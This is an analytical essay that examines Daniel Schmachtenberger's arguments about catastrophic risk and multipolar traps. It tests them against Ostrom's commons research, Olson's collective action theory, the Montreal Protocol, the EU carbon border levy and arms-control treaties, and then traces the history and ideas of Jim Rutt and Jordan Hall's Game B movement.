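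### Is breaking always easier than building?

The third generator best supports the missing premise, so the two-generator versions have lost something important. Schmachtenberger observes that a killer can end in a second a life that took twenty years to raise to adulthood, and that a crew can demolish in minutes a building that took a year or more to build. Only a few of the possible ways to arrange the parts of a civilization work.

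Yet most buildings stand for decades, because few people want to destroy them and others guard them. Fridman made a similar objection. He said that he and many smarter people could easily think of ways to hurt a lot of people, and asked why mass murder was so rare. He suspected that people competent enough to do it seldom want to. Schmachtenberger partly agreed, but replied that in a large enough population a tiny minority is enough, and that people can increasingly use destructive tools they could never have built.

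Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million would destroy civilization given the chance. The world's 8 billion people would then include 80 such people. If only one in 10,000 of those has the necessary skill and equipment, the expected number of capable destroyers is 0.008, so there is probably none. If cheap tools raise the share to one in ten, the expected number is eight. Schmachtenberger is right that cheap tools can undo a protection that depends on skill being rare. But other people can restrict access, for instance by controlling who may buy a dangerous ingredient.

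### The "NP-hard" claim

Schmachtenberger describes the other half of the third generator in mathematical terms. He told Rutt that the work of inventing a technology can be expressed as a polynomial, while the work of making sure that it will cause no harm in the long run is "NP hard". Rutt agreed at once, but the claim doesn't meet the exact definition of that term.

Computer scientists classify a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows as the problem gets bigger. If the work grows as the square of the size, which is a kind of polynomial growth, doubling the size quadruples the work. With other methods, the work grows much faster. Testing every setting of 30 switches takes about a billion trials, and each additional switch doubles the number. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a university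 can fit its exams into ten time slots without a clash for any student, since a timetable may be hard to find but is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Schmachtenberger's statement that safety analysis is NP-hard is an analogy. Proving it would require defining safety analysis as a precise problem, including how to describe the technology and the world, what counts as harm and over how many years. It would also require showing that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also quickly solve a known hard problem, such as exam timetabling. Schmachtenberger did neither, and he didn't define the problem of "inventing a technology" either, so it can't be shown to take polynomial time.

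Even a theorem might matter less than it seems, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Exam timetabling is NP-hard, yet universities produce workable timetables every year. Engineers can choose designs simple enough to check, and drug companies can run trials. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in a thousand. Trials are much less likely to detect harms that take thirty years to develop or that appear only when the whole world uses the product, and his worry about those harms is well founded.

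Rutt supported the claim with a different difficulty, that of forecasting chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast them for long, because tiny differences in the starting conditions lead to very different outcomes. A faster computer wouldn't solve this, because the forecaster lacks information. Similarly, nobody could have calculated what lead does to children's brains without some evidence about lead and brains.

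It is plausible, as the analogy suggests, that checking a technology's distant effects usually takes far more work than inventing it. In The Great Simplification (2024), Schmachtenberger argued that a technology with a non-trivial chance of causing irreversible catastrophe should have to be proved safe. With leaded petrol, he said, the law intervened only after the damage was done. His rule is sensible if "proving" means producing strong evidence. But if safety analysis were infeasible, no developer could meet the standard, and the rule would forbid every technology it covered. Rutt raised this difficulty in 2019, when he said that the argument seemed to mean "don't ever do anything".

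### Does the list cover everything?

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that he could prove that every catastrophic risk comes from the three generators, but not in the time they had. In his written version, he lists two generators and asserts that the list is complete, but gives no proof.

The written version limits the claim to "(human induced)" risks, which excludes obvious counterexamples such as a ten-kilometre asteroid or a supervolcano. The P2P Foundation notes likewise put asteroids and solar flares in a separate category. The notes describe a flare strong enough to knock out the power grid and destabilise the cooling of nuclear power stations. In the medieval period, such a flare would have caused little more than unusual lights in the sky, so the catastrophe depends on the second generator as well as on the sun. The generators therefore help explain some natural risks that the restriction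 excludes, though no change in human behaviour would make the asteroid itself less likely.

Accidents without rivals test the narrower claim. In a world with one biological laboratory, no competitors and no deadline, a worn seal could still let an engineered virus escape. The two-generator list doesn't cover this case, which involves no rivalry and no complicated system depleting a complex one. The longer list covers it because the laboratory's designers overlooked something, but that description fits every accident. The division that Schmachtenberger gave Fridman, between intended and unintended harm, covers every human-made disaster because every harm is one or the other, so it wouldn't help a safety inspector find the worn seal.

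Schmachtenberger also predicted a collapse that seems to have none of the three causes. He told Rutt that a state with total surveillance might escape multipolar traps but would still fail, because it would innovate too slowly to keep up with a changing environment.

### Necessary and sufficient

Schmachtenberger also told Rutt that solving the three generators is both necessary and sufficient for a civilization that does not destroy itself. The second row of the table is a counterexample in principle to the claim that it is necessary, because a civilization whose risk halves every decade will probably last even if its states and companies remain rivals. Whether any real civilization could manage this is an empirical question. The wording of the first generator also suggests that a civilization could last without ending rivalry. If the danger is rivalry multiplied by power, people can reduce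 it either by making contests less harmful or by abolishing them.

He is equally doubtful about removing risks one at a time. He told Future Thinkers that solving ocean dead zones or plastic pollution separately would delay collapse by a year at most. If the 1% yearly risk consists of ten independent risks of 0.1% each, removing one raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 40% and the average wait for disaster from 100 years to 111. If a single risk accounts for half the total, removing it raises the chance to 61% and doubles the wait. How much piecemeal work achieves therefore depends on how evenly the danger is spread, which effective altruists try to find out by estimating each risk separately.

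A lasting civilization may not have to eliminate the second generator either. A water pipe can't repair itself, but a system of pipes and plumbers can. Schmachtenberger's concern about long supply chains is more convincing. He noted that his computer took six continents to make, and that during the pandemic farmers in northern Africa and Iran lost crops to locusts because pesticides didn't arrive. But trade also lets a country buy food from abroad when its own harvest fails. Long supply chains make some disasters worse and others milder, so the balance has to be worked out case by case.

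He also wants people to close every "open loop", meaning any process that uses up a resource and piles up waste. He says natural systems have closed theirs completely, but coal is a counterexample. It consists of ancient plants that nothing decomposed, and it lay harmlessly in the ground for some 300 million years. A civilization can live with an open loop as long as people change what they do before the resource runs out or the waste becomes dangerous.

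He also supports the second generator with history, saying that all earlier civilizations eventually failed. He cites Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, but Tainter argues that societies collapse because each new layer of organisation requires more resources and brings less benefit. That could happen even to a society that used its forests sustainably.

"Sufficient" means that any civilization that solves the three will last. Ending rivalry would still leave accidents, and Schmachtenberger himself argues that no safety analysis can foresee them all. In Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, he adds that a new civilization should be antifragile, meaning that it grows stronger from shocks. But a civilization can learn only from shocks that it survives. Unless its remaining risk keeps falling, even a civilization without rivals will eventually end, for the same reason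 as the one in the first row of the table. Schmachtenberger could answer that wiser people would keep reducing the risk, but he would then have to show why people who are still rivals could not do the same.

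## The argument that law and treaties cannot end the traps

An obvious reply to Schmachtenberger is that governments, which exist partly to stop people from ruining what they share, should do that job better. Rutt made this argument on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, though he was playing the "cheerful skeptic" and not necessarily stating his own belief. He suggested that Americans could take money out of politics, perhaps by amending the constitution, and then put a high price on the harms that companies pass on to everyone else. Instead of thousands of detailed regulations, he proposed a dozen or so powerful policies, including a carbon tax that would start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year for fifteen years, to $200. When Schmachtenberger objected that some countries would refuse to charge the tax, Rutt proposed a tariff on their goods equal to the missing amount.

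Schmachtenberger had already called the general plan "formally impossible". Taken literally, this means that no law or treaty could ever end the traps, however well designed, so one lasting success would refute it. Later in the same conversation he softened the claim, saying that "you can use law to bind economics to a limited degree". His reasons are still worth testing one at a time, because some are much better than others.

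### Markets without a ruler

He began with markets, where nobody plans for the whole. He argued that any system coordinated only from the bottom up will fall into multipolar traps if its members can invent new tools, and that people therefore create a state.

This is a fair criticism of pure libertarianism, but people can also organise from below without buying and selling. Rutt had mentioned Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, but Schmachtenberger did not discuss her in his answer. She studied fishermen, herders and farmers who share a resource. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that such people were trapped in overuse and that someone outside had to impose a solution. Economists usually recommended private ownership or government control. Ostrom (2008), in *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions*, reports that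 "some (but not all)" groups instead write their own rules, follow them as long as they believe most others do, watch one another, and punish cheats even at a loss to themselves.

Standard theory did not predict this. Anyone in the group benefits from a good rule, including people who did nothing to create or enforce it, so each user should leave that work to the others. Ostrom spent weeks looking for specific rules that the long-lasting systems had in common and found none. She then looked for something more general and arrived at eight regularities:

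- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- Users who get more of the benefit bear more of the cost.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors who are users, or who answer to users, keep watch.
- A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
- Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
- The government recognises the users' right to organise.
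- In large systems, small groups belong to bigger ones that manage what the small groups share.

The small penalties puzzled Ostrom. According to the economics of crime, a fine should outweigh the expected gain, as with the ten firms on the river, but many of these communities charge a first offender far less than he could make by cheating. Her explanation is that he learns from the penalty that people noticed and still trust him. To sustain cooperation, theorists often rely on the threat that others will respond to one cheat by abandoning restraint for good, but the harvesters in the cases her colleagues examined did not do this.

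Being able to see what others do matters here, as in Schmachtenberger's small tribes, and people can arrange it. In one Peruvian community, farmers water neighbouring plots in sequence, so those waiting their turn can see how much the others take. Two forests in Nepal show the value of letting users make the rules. Jyalachitti had badly deteriorated as a national forest, but it has grown back considerably since the government handed it to a group of local users in 1992. In nearby Dhulikhel, where a government office still runs the forest and users have no say, conditions were getting worse.

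One of Ostrom's students, Michael Cox, coded 33 articles in which other scholars had tested the principles. In 73% of the cases the findings moderately or highly supported them, and only one study strongly challenged them. This is enough to refute the view that people who share a resource need an owner or a ruler. It doesn't prove that the users of a failing fishery could save it by adopting the principles, since groups that manage to adopt them may already trust each other more than most.

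The atmosphere is much less promising. No one can fence it off from outsiders, its 8 billion users can't meet to discuss the rules, and no world government exists to back up those rules. The last principle offers the best hope, since a treaty can bind governments while each government deals with its own companies. But this requires governments to deal with them honestly, and Schmachtenberger doubts that they do.

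### Who writes the law

He pointed out that a government consists of people. Judges, politicians and lobbyists all have incomes and careers to protect in the economy that the law is supposed to restrain. Rutt replied that every company has the same problem with its employees and builds structures to keep them roughly in line. Rutt was right that the problem is ordinary. Bad incentives are a reason to have auditors, courts and opposition parties, but they don't show that these institutions will fail.

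Schmachtenberger makes a better argument about money, concluding that "economics is deeper than law" as a source of power. If a politician proposes a costly law, everyone who would have to pay can fund her opponent. Campaign finance reform would help, but the legislators who would have to pass it won their seats under the present system, and donors can hide behind offshore accounts and think tanks. A multinational can also threaten to move its headquarters and pay its taxes elsewhere.

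Rutt recognised this as close to the work of the economist Mancur Olson and recommended his book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson explains the central idea in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), using the example of identical firms. If an industry has two firms, each gets half of what its own lobbying wins for both. With ten firms, each gets a tenth, and in a group of a million, each member gets a millionth. The incentive to contribute therefore shrinks as the group grows, until it disappears.

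Suppose a clean-air rule would cost two firms $50 million each and be worth $1 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain twice as much as the firms would lose. But either firm could sensibly spend $10 million on a campaign that raised the chance of blocking the rule by more than 20 percentage points. No citizen has a selfish reason to spend more than a dollar, and a dollar would almost certainly not affect whether the rule passes.

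Large groups can overcome this if they have what Olson calls "selective incentives", rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person has contributed. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives. Consumers and the unemployed seldom have anything similar, so Olson expected organised pressure to favour people who are already well placed, though not in every case.

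Schmachtenberger's argument requires money to beat law in nearly every case, and his own example of leaded petrol is a counterexample. The law did intervene, though very late, after Americans had lost "a billion IQ points" by his estimate on The Great Simplification. Small groups beat large ones, but there are often small groups on both sides. In this case, it helped that lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting widely in the 1970s, so a rich and well-organised industry needed unleaded fuel.

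Olson's reasoning also offers more hope for treaties. The world has about 200 governments, and on many questions only a dozen or so matter much. Those few governments should be better at bargaining with each other than a million strangers would be, for the same reason that an industry with few firms is good at lobbying.

### Governments that compete

Schmachtenberger expects law and treaties to fail because governments are in a trap of their own. A country that taxes carbon loses business to countries that don't, and its voters then demand repeal. He thought the same competition would punish a country that limited inequality. If one of two equally rich countries capped the wealth of its richest citizens at ten times that of its poorest, he said, it would lose a war to the other, because one very rich man can coordinate with himself better than a million people can with each other. Twentieth-century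 history gives this little support. The United States raised its top rate of income tax to 94% during the Second World War and still mobilised very well.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best test of the wider argument. CFCs were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, and did the same damage wherever people released them, so a country could hope to keep using them while others stopped. The original treaty required members to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by about 1999. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and members have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

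Members of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that stayed out by refusing to trade the controlled chemicals with them, without threatening military force. Staying out therefore became more expensive with each country that joined. The treaty took effect only after eleven countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early signatories did not have to act alone. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to convert their factories, more than $4 billion so far.

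The problem was also unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, with about a quarter of world output, could expect to sell the replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part. If that estimate was roughly right, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, was never in a trap, since it did best by cutting whatever other countries did. American companies were in a trap, because a purely national law would have left them competing with foreign producers who could still use the old chemicals.

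Some people did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air-sampling instruments had detected the emissions from hundreds of miles away. Emissions then fell sharply, and the cheating delayed the recovery of the ozone layer a little.

### Rutt's tariff, seven years later

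Carbon dioxide is a harder case, because it comes from almost everything people make or burn. The European Union has nevertheless built something very like Rutt's tariff, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. According to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*, the full version began on 1 January 2026 and exempts small importers, which supposedly frees 90% of operators while leaving at least 99% of the emissions covered.

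Importers must surrender one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making their goods. The price follows what European producers pay for their own permits at auction, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026. The latest price, for the third quarter, is €82.32, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. Both prices are within the range Rutt proposed.

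However, the levy has so far put little financial pressure on importers. Delsuax (2026), in *The CBAM Definitive Phase*, notes that certificates go on sale only in February 2027 and that importers must surrender the first ones by the end of that September. European producers also still get many permits free, and importers receive a matching discount. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, the discount starts at 97.5% of a benchmark level of emissions and ends in 2034. An importer whose steel just meets the benchmark therefore owes about €2 a tonne for the third quarter, instead of the €82 it would owe without the discount.

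Schmachtenberger objected in 2019 that Brazil or Russia would go on buying untaxed Chinese goods, so China would keep growing and voters in the taxing country would revolt. The EU partly answers this by deducting any carbon price the producer has already paid at home from its charge on imports. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of steel, each of which emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the full European price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If it sells 60 tonnes of steel to Europe, importers there owe €9,600. A carbon price of €80 at home would raise €16,000, of which €9,600 would merely replace the European bill. If the country sells only 10 tonnes to Europe, the same policy replaces just €1,600 and costs its steelmakers another €14,400. It can't avoid this by taxing exports alone, because the EU accepts only schemes that also cover goods sold at home.

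The levy therefore gives Europe's close trading partners a good reason to tax carbon, but gives other countries only a weak one. An exporter can also send Europe the steel from its cleanest mill and sell the rest to Brazil, without reducing its total emissions. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that now qualify. The levy can't be credited with all of them, since South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015, years before the EU proposed the levy.

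The political pressure that Schmachtenberger predicted has also appeared. Delsuax reported in March 2026 that some trading partners saw the levy as protectionism, some European industries feared for their competitiveness, and some policymakers wanted to suspend it for fertilisers to help farmers. But the Commission proposed strengthening the levy in December 2025, by extending it to some products made further along the supply chain and making it harder to evade, according to the National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The levy will be a fairer test once importers have paid full price for a few years.

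### Where force runs out

Schmachtenberger's last reason is that a law depends on someone able to enforce it. He told Rutt that the United Nations can't order a nuclear power to disarm, because the answer would be "What are you going to do? Invade us?" He expected small groups to acquire similar immunity. The police could do nothing to someone with a pandemic weapon set to go off when they died. He thought only total surveillance could prevent this, and he considered that a dead end too.

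He is right that nobody can compel a nuclear power, but governments have accepted many limits voluntarily. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed as much as the treaties did. The remaining warheads are enough for a catastrophe. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

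Governments have banned both biological and chemical weapons by treaty, but only the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons for almost two decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit factories and storage sites. Its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 72,000 tonnes, with the United States finishing last, in 2023. Even so, Syria joined in 2013, handed over the weapons it declared, and, according to international investigators, used sarin again in 2017.

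Inspection is only part of the explanation. Gas is a poor weapon against soldiers with masks and protective suits, so armies lost less by giving it up. Germ weapons are also much easier to hide, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, which is one reason governments have never agreed on how to inspect for them.

The law has also failed to deter a small group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Its earlier attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin seem to have harmed nobody, but the law might not deter a better-equipped successor either. However, Schmachtenberger's example begins once the weapon exists, and the law can control dangerous ingredients before then.

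### Impossible, or only harder

Rutt eventually proposed that they "stipulate" that there was no way out within the present system, and they moved on to what might replace it. Schmachtenberger never proved his claim that a way out was "formally impossible", and the Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that no such proof exists. Governments with no ruler above them made that treaty, and it ended a trap that companies were in.

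The record fits much better with a weaker claim, that law and treaties work less well as the stakes rise, the number of players grows and cheating becomes easier to hide. CFCs had few producers and cheap substitutes, and they were detectable in the air. The Soviet Union could hide its germ weapons programme among ordinary laboratories, and its leaders believed that their country's survival might depend on the programme.

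The weaker claim is still alarming where a single cheat can do irreparable damage. Suppose each party to a treaty has only a 0.1% chance of breaking it in a given year. The chance that all of them comply that year is 99% with ten parties and 37% with a thousand. Such a treaty would work very well for CFCs or carbon, where one offender in a thousand hardly matters. A treaty like this on engineered plagues would probably fail within a year or two, unless people also limited the ability to create one to very few parties.

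## Game A and Game B

In 2012 Rutt helped start a political party with a short list of sweeping reforms, and Game B began as a way to recruit people for it. He defended the same approach in 2019, when he argued that a dozen strong laws might be enough.

### From a party to a civilization

In Denizen's podcast interview *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt said he and Hall got to know each other through the Santa Fe Institute, where a three- or four-hour conversation in about 2008 showed them how closely they agreed. He said that in 2012 he wrote 64 pages on what was wrong with society and what might fix it, and sent them to Hall first. According to america2.news' *Part Six*, the paper proposed a new design for the American monetary system, and Hall suggested bringing in his friend Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist.

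That September, eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia. They decided to found a political party, though by Rutt's account they knew nothing about them. They met again about every six weeks, and by the end of the year 25 or 30 core members had launched the Emancipation Party. Its programme included a "citizenship wage" (a basic income for everyone), new monetary and financial systems, radical transparency and an end to the war on drugs.

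Rutt remained proud of these ideas but came to think them too narrow. The founders had assumed that adding ten reforms to the existing state and economy would be enough. Over about five meetings, they concluded that society adapts too slowly to keep up with its technology, and that changing this would take a new culture as well as new laws. Hall had drawn Game B on their whiteboard as a ramp leading people to the party, but Game B became the main project and the party faded. Rutt now described the goal as a new "civilization-level social operating system", which meant going far beyond what an elected party could enact.

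The party's failure is poor evidence that legal reform can't work. The party had few members and a membership scheme that Rutt admitted was too complicated, and it faced an electoral system that disadvantages any third party. Its failure doesn't show whether a citizenship wage would succeed.

The broader project didn't last much longer. Members tried to raise philanthropic money and to build their own discussion site from a copy of Reddit's code. One faction wanted to redesign institutions, while another thought people had to work on themselves first. The group had perhaps a hundred members at most when it broke up in what Rutt called "rancor and argument". He declared "spore mode", asking members to carry the ideas away like the spores of a fern, which can lie in the ground for decades until conditions suit them.

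Rutt admitted that the members "never even had a conversation on governance." They assumed that a way of governing themselves would emerge, but none did. This is awkward for a movement whose first principle is self-organisation, though it is unsurprising given Ostrom's research. The groups she studied organised themselves by agreeing on who could change the rules, who would keep watch and how to settle disputes. Denizen's host, Jenny Stefanotti, suggested that scattering may have been the right form of governance for such a complex project, and Rutt thought this wise. But scattering frees people from having to act together when they disagree, which the members of any civilization must do.

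Accounts of these events differ by about a year. Rebel Wisdom, a media project that interviewed some of the founders in 2019, says Rutt gathered the group in 2013 and the in-person work failed after a year. The dates are consistent if the party began in 2012 and Game B replaced it as the main project in 2013. *A Journey to GameB*, a course on the website Wikiversity, also dates "GameB 1.0" to 2013. If so, the group broke up in late 2013 or early 2014. In 2014 Rutt opened a Facebook group for the veterans, who posted about once a month.

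Hall, Schmachtenberger and Landry meanwhile developed the theory in San Diego. Around 2018 the term "Game B" began to spread on social media, and people who searched for it found Rutt's quiet Facebook group. The group grew to several thousand members, with 18 or 20 subgroups on subjects such as parenting and education. Hall had little to do with this revival. He told Denizen that it made the idea better known but also turned it, to some extent, into "pop music".

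### What the two names mean

The founders use "Game A" for at least three different things. *A Journey to GameB* equates it with the present state of Western civilization. Singularity University credits that article to Rutt, and the course adapts it. In the Denizen interview, Hall uses the term far more broadly, dating Game A from the rise of agriculture, when people built hierarchies that could coordinate far more than a forager band could. These societies overwhelmed the bands around them, but they also made people more like ants, each with a narrow part to play. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP26 Jordan Hall on the Game B Emergence* (2019), he instead described Game A as a logic in which rivals compete for power with ever better technology and take risks they themselves consider reckless because they expect to lose otherwise.

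The farmers and herders in Ostrom's work, who share a resource under rules they enforce themselves, belong to Game A if the term means agricultural civilization, but mostly don't if it means reckless competition. Of the meanings of Game A, only reckless competition comes close to a multipolar trap, and people engage in it in some parts of their lives and not in others.

The course lists four fundamentals of Game B, which is to be self-organised, network-oriented, decentralised and "metastable", meaning that it lasts for perhaps a few hundred years or more while constantly adapting. None of these requires people to treat each other well. Feudal Europe also arose without a designer, ran on a web of personal obligations, had weak central power and lasted for centuries. Rutt would have hated the comparison, since Rowson recalls him calling Game B the "fifth attractor" and listing neofeudalism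 among the four bad futures it was meant to replace. The course's further aims therefore matter more than the four fundamentals. They are that honesty should no longer put people at a disadvantage and that everybody should be able to live with autonomy and dignity.

The Game B wiki, which Rowson quotes at length, adds the idea of mutual gain. It describes an "omni-win" civilization, in which everyone benefits, and contrasts an infinite game, whose players want to keep playing, with a finite one, whose players want to win. Its most exact definition of Game B is any cooperative, mutually beneficial system that can outcompete exploitative ones by attracting willing participants. This definition is testable, but it makes success part of the meaning. Under it, a generous community that went bankrupt because its neighbours undercut it would never have been Game B. The definition is therefore no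 reason to expect that generous communities will win.

Hall thinks that fixed definitions mislead people who want "to be done with thinking", though others can use them as a guide. On The Jim Rutt Show, he offered several descriptions of Game B and asked listeners to look for what they had in common. One was the ability to handle complexity without relying on complicated systems. He told Denizen that he liked the wiki partly because its writers had organised themselves, with no involvement from him or Rutt. Rutt also thought that a loose description was realistic while people were still exploring.

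Proponents can reasonably leave Game B undefined while they are still inquiring into it, since nobody in 1700 could have defined an industrial economy either. But this is less reasonable when they also predict that Game B will outcompete Game A, because a prediction can only be tested if its terms keep the same meaning until the outcome is known.

### Cases that are both

Hall also said on the show that everyone already plays Game B, most at "level zero". This makes Game B a matter of degree, which describes real institutions better than a division into two opposed civilizations does.

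Stefanotti raised the cases of permaculture, a way of farming modelled on natural ecosystems, and the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of mining new ones. Rutt counted both as parts of Game B, but said Game A would also adopt the circular economy because it is a good strategy. Hall thought that anyone who applied the ethics of permaculture to everything would arrive at Game B, but that the circular economy would not tend to lead there. On this view, a practice counts as Game B because of where its principles lead. But people can take the same principles in different directions, and two permaculture farmers can still compete for the same field.

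Science is harder to classify as Game A or Game B. A published proof is as useful to a mathematician's rivals as to her, but scientists also compete for credit, grants and jobs, which can make them hasty. Rivalry also gives them a strong motive to find mistakes in celebrated results, so a movement that wanted to end it would need another way to catch those mistakes.

Parents feed their children without tracking what they are owed, so a family looks like a small piece of Game B. The same devotion leads parents to outbid other families for a house near a good school. A workers' cooperative may share profits and votes equally among its members and still drive a competitor out of business. In both cases, cooperation within the group makes it better at competing with outsiders.

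Open-source software mixes Game A and Game B differently. Anyone can copy and change it, and a user who fixes a fault can share the fix with everybody. Companies also pay programmers to improve it, sometimes to weaken a rival that sells something similar. The Game B group could copy Reddit's code because Reddit, a business that sells advertising, had published it.

In a regulated market, two carmakers can compete hard on price and comfort while obeying the same limit on exhaust fumes. Rutt told Denizen that, for civilization to last, Americans, Canadians and Australians would have to take about 80% less from the Earth, and Europeans perhaps 60% less. Governments could in principle set limits that strict and let companies compete on everything else. Schmachtenberger would reply that the companies would use their money to remove the limits. This objection is serious, but calling the market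 Game A doesn't settle whether rules can withstand lobbying.

### Communities of 150

Rutt was mainly interested in small communities. He started from the work of Robin Dunbar, a British anthropologist, who argued that forager groups seldom grew much beyond 150 people because human minds can't keep track of many more relationships. Hall, like Schmachtenberger, thinks people in groups that small have little to gain by cheating, because they will keep dealing with one another.

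Dunbar's number is less certain than Rutt and Hall suggest. When Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated the calculation from primate brains in 2021, one of their methods gave a range from 4 to 520. Rutt also allowed for communities up to ten times Dunbar's number, but 1,500 people can't all know one another, so the argument from memory doesn't apply to communities that large. The original Game B group was well within the limit when it broke up, which shows that small size alone doesn't keep a group together. But its members mostly lived far apart and could leave easily, so it is a poor test of whether a village would last.

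Relations between communities pose the larger difficulty. If all 8 billion people lived in groups of 150, there would be about 53 million groups, and most would be strangers to one another. Rutt proposed designing "protocols" before building any technology. He compared them with TCP/IP, the shared rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and imagined similar rules for messages, goods and people passing between communities. But TCP/IP lets two computers communicate whoever owns them, so it carries fraud as reliably as honest mail. Similarly, a trade protocol would help communities make bargains, but somebody would still have to deal with communities that broke them.

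### Surviving among rivals

Any Game B community will begin as a tiny minority in a world it considers ruthless. If it refuses weapons, advertising or long working hours, rivals that use them may overwhelm it, as cultures with ploughs overwhelmed those without. If it adopts them to survive, it becomes another rival.

The Amish have avoided both outcomes so far. Each community chooses which technologies to accept, and *A Journey to GameB* recommends learning from their approach. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. They have managed this without outcompeting anyone, in a country whose courts and army protect them even though they refuse to fight for it. A minority can therefore live by different rules inside Game A for a long time if a stronger power tolerates and defends it.

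The course begins with that kind of shelter and eventually gives it up:

| Stage | What it involves | Guessed date |
|---|---|---|
| PreB | Individuals prepare, but no group lives a whole Game B life | 2021 |
| ProtoB | Many communities try to live one, each in its own way | 2021 or 2022 |
| EarlyB | A few million people live outside the authority of any Game A state | About 2045 |
| GameB | A civilization of at least hundreds of millions governs itself | About 2090 |

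Much of the advice for PreB would suit anyone, such as exercising, paying off the most expensive debts, learning a trade like plumbing or welding, and finding like-minded people nearby. In a ProtoB, people would start to pool parts of their lives. Some members might share land and work, while others kept their jobs and shared a school, childcare and dinners. At a minimum, a ProtoB should make life cheaper and ensure that no member in good standing is ever homeless or friendless. The course suggests building larger ProtoBs out of "Dunbars", face-to-face groups of up to 150 adults who look after local matters such as housing and food. It warns that farming is very hard and pays badly.

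Rutt wanted many ProtoBs with different rules, for example with full, partial or no economic equality, so that people could compare the results. This is a sensible approach when nobody knows which rules work best. Members could move between ProtoBs, and the course expects refugees from communities that fail or turn "evil". Unlike most ecovillages, ProtoBs would be designed from the start to trade and exchange members.

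But ProtoBs could also fall into a multipolar trap among themselves. The course teaches them not to regard one another as competitors, yet it predicts that the most successful will grow and merge until the largest might have millions of members. Suppose one community spends a tenth of its income on recruiting and another spends the same amount on its elderly. The first will probably grow faster, and observers may conclude that its way of life is better.

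The timetable is also demanding, though the course calls its dates crude guesses. If ten communities of 150 people each had existed in 2022, they would have had to grow by about 37% a year to reach 2 million by 2045, compared with about 3.5% a year for the Amish.

EarlyB is the hardest step. It needs a territory where no state has authority over the ProtoBs, which the course suggests could come about through a failed state, a sympathetic party taking control of the government, or a revolution. PreB and ProtoB people need only be a clear majority there, so a large minority might never have agreed to join. The new society would also lose the protection of a larger state while still needing to buy computer chips and aircraft from Game A. According to the course, it would have to coexist peacefully with its neighbours, but that also depends on the neighbours, and the movement itself describes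 them as inclined to take what they can.

### The promised advantage

Hall thinks that Game B can succeed against stronger rivals because its members will think better together. He told Denizen that a far more powerful "collective intelligence" is one of its main strategic assets. The wiki calls Game B the best condition for creative collaboration and therefore for innovation. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of Hall's 2019 conversation with Rutt, Game A has more power today, but Game B's capacity to innovate will grow faster. On this account, Game B has to direct that capacity towards wisdom first, because faster technology without wisdom would only bring disaster sooner.

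If Game B grows faster than Game A, it will eventually overtake it, but this may take a long time. If Game A has a thousand times as much power and grows by 3% a year, a Game B that grows by 6% needs about 240 years to catch up. A Game B that puts wisdom first will presumably need longer, and it will be vulnerable throughout.

There is also little evidence yet that the advantage exists at scale. Rutt called the basic skill "coherence", in which people with shared knowledge and values trust one another enough to work together unusually well. He said he had reached it fairly often with one other person, but that it was harder in a group of three, harder still in a group of four, and unrealistic on a 25-person video call.

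Rivals might copy whatever works, which Hall could welcome in some cases. The course imagines a chain of garages known to be skilled and rigorously honest. If competitors had to become honest to keep their customers, Game B would have spread without defeating anyone. The mechanics would also have an advantage if they owned the business, because they could keep a garage open as long as it covered their wages and costs, while outside investors might close it because another earned more.

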